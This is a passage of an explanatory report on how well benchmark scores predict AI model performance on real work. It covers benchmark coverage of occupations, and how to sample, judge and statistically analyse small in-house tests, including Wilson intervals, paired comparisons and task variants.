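A correlation also depends on which models are in the sample. In the invented table at the start of this section, arithmetic and law scores have a correlation of 0.99 across all six models. Among the top three, the order is reversed, with U best at arithmetic and worst at law. The high correlation comes from the large gaps between weak and strong models.

Real data have the same weakness. Epoch AI points out that METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and that models so far apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. Zhu cites a thesis by Ryan Kearns (2026) in which adjusting for model size lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48.

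The error in Zhu's best predictions gives a rough idea of how much this matters. They missed by 0.433 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the typical spread of all the models on the benchmark. If the errors for two models are independent and normally distributed, the chance that the model with the higher predicted score really does better is

Φ( *d* / (0.433 × √2) ),

where *d* is the gap between the two predictions and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution:

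| Gap between predictions | Chance of picking the better model |
|---|---|
| 0.1 standard deviations | 56% |
| 0.25 | 66% |
| 0.5 | 79% |
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | more than 99.9% |

The leading models usually belong near the top of this table. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues found that the ten best were within about 0.2 units of one another, on a scale where Claude 2 and GPT-5 were 1.25 units apart. A buyer can safely use a leaderboard to rule out a model from two years ago. Using it to choose between this month's top two may be little better than guessing, even when the work is just another benchmark.

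## How can someone estimate performance on a task that no benchmark covers?

Predicting one benchmark from another helps only if some benchmark resembles the work in question, and for most jobs none does. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 work benchmarks with O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's list of occupations and their tasks. Mercor used a language model to match each benchmark prompt to the O\*NET tasks it resembles, and counted a task as covered if at least five prompts matched it. The benchmarks covered only 924 of the 18,797 tasks, and only 208 of the 923 occupations had at least one covered task. Those 208 included 29 of the 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, 21 of the 51 in office and administrative work, and 12 of the 89 among healthcare practitioners.

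Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no benchmark coverage. Some of those hours go to physical work that no language model could do, so the gap in office work is probably smaller. Mercor also has a commercial interest in finding gaps. It says its business is connecting experts with AI labs and measuring AI with its APEX benchmarks, which are among the 29 on its list. It acknowledges that the list is incomplete and leaves out benchmarks that models have nearly solved, and that these omissions make coverage look too low.

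University researchers found a similar imbalance when they matched 43 agent benchmarks to O\*NET (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026, *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*). The benchmarks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which employs 7.6% of US workers. About 88% of management work is digital, but only 1.4% of the benchmark examples involve management. Legal work accounts for 0.3% of the 19,179 examples, or about 58. Mercor counts five of the seven legal occupations as covered, so an occupation can be counted as covered with very little testing.

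According to *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* (Nordqvist, 2026), a Stanford project interviewed 132 workers in six occupations and identified 79 tasks with no counterpart in O\*NET. Where a benchmark does exist, Brand and Burnham point out that its tasks tend to be well defined and self-contained.

A public score can also be a poor guide to new tasks of the same kind. Mercor wrote an unpublished extension of OpenAI's GDPval. Claude Opus 5 scored 85.6% on the public tasks and 62.9% on the new ones. Of five models, Claude Fable 5 scored lowest on the public tasks (78.6%) but highest on the new ones (65.3%). The new tasks may be harder, and Fable 5's 2.4-point lead may be due to chance. Still, a small test on one's own work is worth running even when a benchmark seems to cover that work.

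### Sampling and judging real work

Suppose a housing association wants a model to draft replies to tenants who ask for repairs. The association could pick 100 requests at random from the past year's records, along with whatever photographs and policies the staff had at the time. Random selection matters because staff who choose examples from memory may pick unusually interesting or tidy ones. Private records are also unlikely to be in a model's training data.

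The association should write down what counts as success before anyone sees a draft. For example, a draft passes if a housing officer would send it after at most two minutes of editing and it contains no promises the association can't keep. If people set the standard after seeing the drafts, they may adjust it to suit the results.

The officers who answer tenants should then judge the drafts without knowing who wrote them. Colleagues' replies to the same requests, mixed in and formatted the same way, provide a human baseline. Reviewers reject some human work too, as METR's maintainers did with a third of the human patches.

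A human baseline can change how we interpret a model's score. For *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026), Mercor paid 12 junior accountants to do simplified tasks from its accounting benchmark, and they scored about 37% on average. Without that figure, a model that scored 50% would have looked poor, even though it did better than the average accountant. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% and finished each attempt in under ten minutes, while most of the accountants' attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours.

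Running each task several times also helps, because a 50% success rate could mean that the model always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the rest, or that it has an even chance on each one. Retrying a failed task helps only in the second case. Miller advises against making a model's output less random just to get steadier scores, because this changes the behaviour being tested.

Repeated runs reduce random error too, but not as much as new tasks do. If the association tests *n* tasks and runs each one *K* times, the variance of the average score is

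(*V* + *W*/*K*)/*n*,

where *V* is the variance in difficulty between tasks and *W* is the average variance between runs of the same task. In Miller's example, the model's chances of success on different tasks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so *V* is 1/12 and *W* is 1/6. With 20 tasks, the standard error is then 11 points for one run each and 8 points for four. Spending the same 80 runs on 80 different tasks reduces it to 5.6 points. So if judging drafts is the main cost, the association should use more tasks first and repeat only some of them.

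### How much a small test can tell

The usual formula for a standard error works badly on small tests. If a model succeeds on all 20 tasks, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model could never fail. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small benchmarks and found that its intervals were too often wrong. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend a Bayesian method or the Wilson interval, which for a success share *p* on *n* tasks is

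( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* ),

with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. The two methods compare as follows:

| Result | Usual formula | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 50% to 90% | 48% to 85% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 70 of 100 | 61% to 79% | 60% to 78% |

Whether 20 tasks are enough depends on the decision. In the calculation for GDPval, trying the model first saved time if it succeeded on more than 27% of tasks. If the tradeoff is similar for another job, 14 successes in 20 would be enough to justify trying the model first, because the whole interval lies above 27%. If mistakes are so serious that the job needs a success rate above 95%, the same result would rule the model out. Showing that a model meets the 95% standard takes far more tasks. Even with no failures, the lower end of the Wilson interval reaches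 95% only after 73 tasks.

These intervals account only for chance in which requests were sampled. If the association tests the model on summer requests and then uses it in winter, when tenants write about broken boilers, the true success rate could easily be outside the interval.

### Two models on the same tasks

When two models attempt the same requests, much of the luck in which requests were chosen affects both equally, since a request that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Suppose model A succeeds on 70 of 100 requests and model B on 62. If they had attempted different requests, the 8-point difference would have a standard error of 6.7 points and could easily be due to chance.

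Now suppose they attempted the same requests, and the results were:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A succeeds** | 60 | 10 |
| **A fails** | 2 | 28 |

The models differ on only 12 requests, and A wins 10 of them. The standard error of the difference falls to 3.4 points. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would happen only about 4% of the time.

Miller also gives a formula for the number of tasks a comparison needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, it is

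*n* = 7.85 × (*D* + 2*W*/*K*)/δ².

Here *D* is the variance, across tasks, of the gap between the two models' chances of success. If difficulty is spread evenly as before and the models' chances have a correlation of 0.5, *D* is 1/12. The formula then gives:

| True difference | One run per task | Five runs per task |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 82 tasks | 30 tasks |
| 10 points | 328 | 118 |
| 3 points | about 3,600 | about 1,300 |

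Miller's example, which leaves out variation between runs, calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 tasks. But it uses 1/9 for *D*, and the correct value of 1/12 gives 727. Comparing models that agree as often as A and B would take fewer tasks than the table suggests. A small organisation can still expect to detect only large differences, and if its test finds none, it may as well choose the cheaper model.

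### Variants are not new tasks

The association could also turn 20 requests into 100 by writing four variants of each. But if the model understands a request, it will probably handle most of the variants, so 100 such results contain less information than 100 separate requests. When each task has *m* versions and the results within a task have a correlation of ρ, the total number of results is worth about

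total / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With five versions and a correlation of 0.5, 100 results are worth about 33. If all five versions always succeed or fail together, they are worth 20.

The same applies to repeated runs. Claude Opus 5's perfect score in Mercor's accounting study came from 20 attempts at only four tasks. The result has a Wilson interval of 84% to 100% if each attempt counts as a separate task, but 51% to 100% if only the four tasks count. The wider interval is a fairer guide to how the model would do on other accounting tasks.

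Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard correction for grouped results still gives confidence intervals that are too narrow when the sample is small. A Bayesian model that lets difficulty vary between groups did better.

### Changes to expect in use

Variants can instead show how well the model copes when requests change. The best source of changes is the association's own records, in which tenants misspell words, describe two repairs in one message, forget to say which room has the leak, or report a fault in a lift that their building doesn't have. Each kind of change should have its own success rate, because an average over all the variants depends on how many of each kind someone happened to write.

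To estimate overall performance, the association can weight each rate by how common that kind of request is. Suppose the model succeeds on 85% of ordinary requests, 60% of those with missing details and 10% of those with a false premise, and that these make up 80%, 15% and 5% of the total. Then the overall rate is

0.80 × 85% + 0.15 × 60% + 0.05 × 10% = 77.5%.

A test with equal numbers of each kind would give 52%.

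Each variant needs checking before use. Golsefid generated variants of 100 arithmetic problems and kept only the 4,473 that passed several checks. Most variants had to keep the original numbers and answer. For rewording, typos and added context, one model checked that the new text still implied the original, and another judged whether the meaning was unchanged or the added text was unnecessary. The second check is essential because a variant can pass the first and still have a different answer. For example, if someone adds "Oliver then gives ten kiwis away" to a problem about kiwis, the new text still implies the original, but the answer changes.

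Questions meant to be unanswerable were checked to make sure they had no answer. A test of missing details in tenants' messages also needs its own marking rule, since a good reply to a tenant who reports a leak without naming the room would ask which room it is in.

Golsefid also recorded how much each variant actually differed from the original, not how much the generating model was told to change it. For most kinds of variant, this was the share of the text that changed. This prevents mild edits from being counted as severe, but it doesn't measure difficulty, because adding the word "not" changes very little text.

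A variant may be harder than the original, so its difficulty needs a separate check. When a variant changes the numbers in a problem, Ivanova and colleagues suggest using a range that includes the original values and suits the context, such as 4 to 40 bouncy balls for a child rather than 85 to 200. For written work, the association could give the original of each request to half of its officers and the variant to the other half. If the officers take longer or make more mistakes on the variants, some of the model's drop in performance is probably due to added difficulty.

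### Predicting which answers will break

Writing and checking variants takes time, so it would help to know in advance which of a model's successes are fragile. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) presents a contest in which entrants predict whether a model that has solved a mathematics problem will still succeed when the problem changes.

Ishraq and colleagues, who entered the contest, describe how the organisers label each case. They take problems that the model always solves, rewrite them in several ways, and find the largest fall in accuracy:

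Δ = max(original accuracy − accuracy on one kind of rewrite).

A success is labeled robust if Δ is at most 0.10 and spurious if Δ is at least 0.25. Cases in between get no label.

Ishraq and colleagues' method uses difficulty as a stand-in for fragility. To measure difficulty, they had Qwen3.5-4B solve 497 olympiad problems and recorded the length of each response. They fitted linear formulas that predict this length from a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it reads a problem. For a new problem, the model only has to read the problem once, without generating an answer. If the predicted length is below a threshold, the method labels success on that problem robust.

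The method was compared with two simpler ones, which gave each model the same label on every problem or used the length of the problem's text:

| Test | Same label every time | Text length | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 labelled cases | 18 correct | 24 correct | 28 correct |
| 14 hidden cases, small models | 9 | not tested | 10 |
| 21 hidden cases, main contest | 12 | 12 | 14 |

The 28 correct predictions are the least reliable of these results, because Ishraq and colleagues had used the robustness labels from the same 34 cases to decide that easier problems should count as robust. Their formulas did not use those labels, but they set the thresholds using scores from the hidden cases. In the main contest, 11 of the 21 cases involved a model too large for them to load, so they used fixed guesses for those, and the gain of two correct predictions came from the other ten.

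The rule also failed on another set of problems. Given one robust and one spurious case, the method rated the robust one as easier 88% of the time on the contest's labelled set but only 35% of the time on problems from MATH, where the opposite rule would have worked better. Ishraq and colleagues suspect the main reason is that one kind of rewrite, which caused most of the failures on MATH, had been applied more often to easy problems.

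A company could not use this method on a closed model, because the method requires access to the model's hidden states. But one of its findings may help with a local test. In all 20 pairs where two of the four small models had labels for the same problem, the labels agreed. If that holds for other work, requests that one model failed on are good ones to try first on its replacement.
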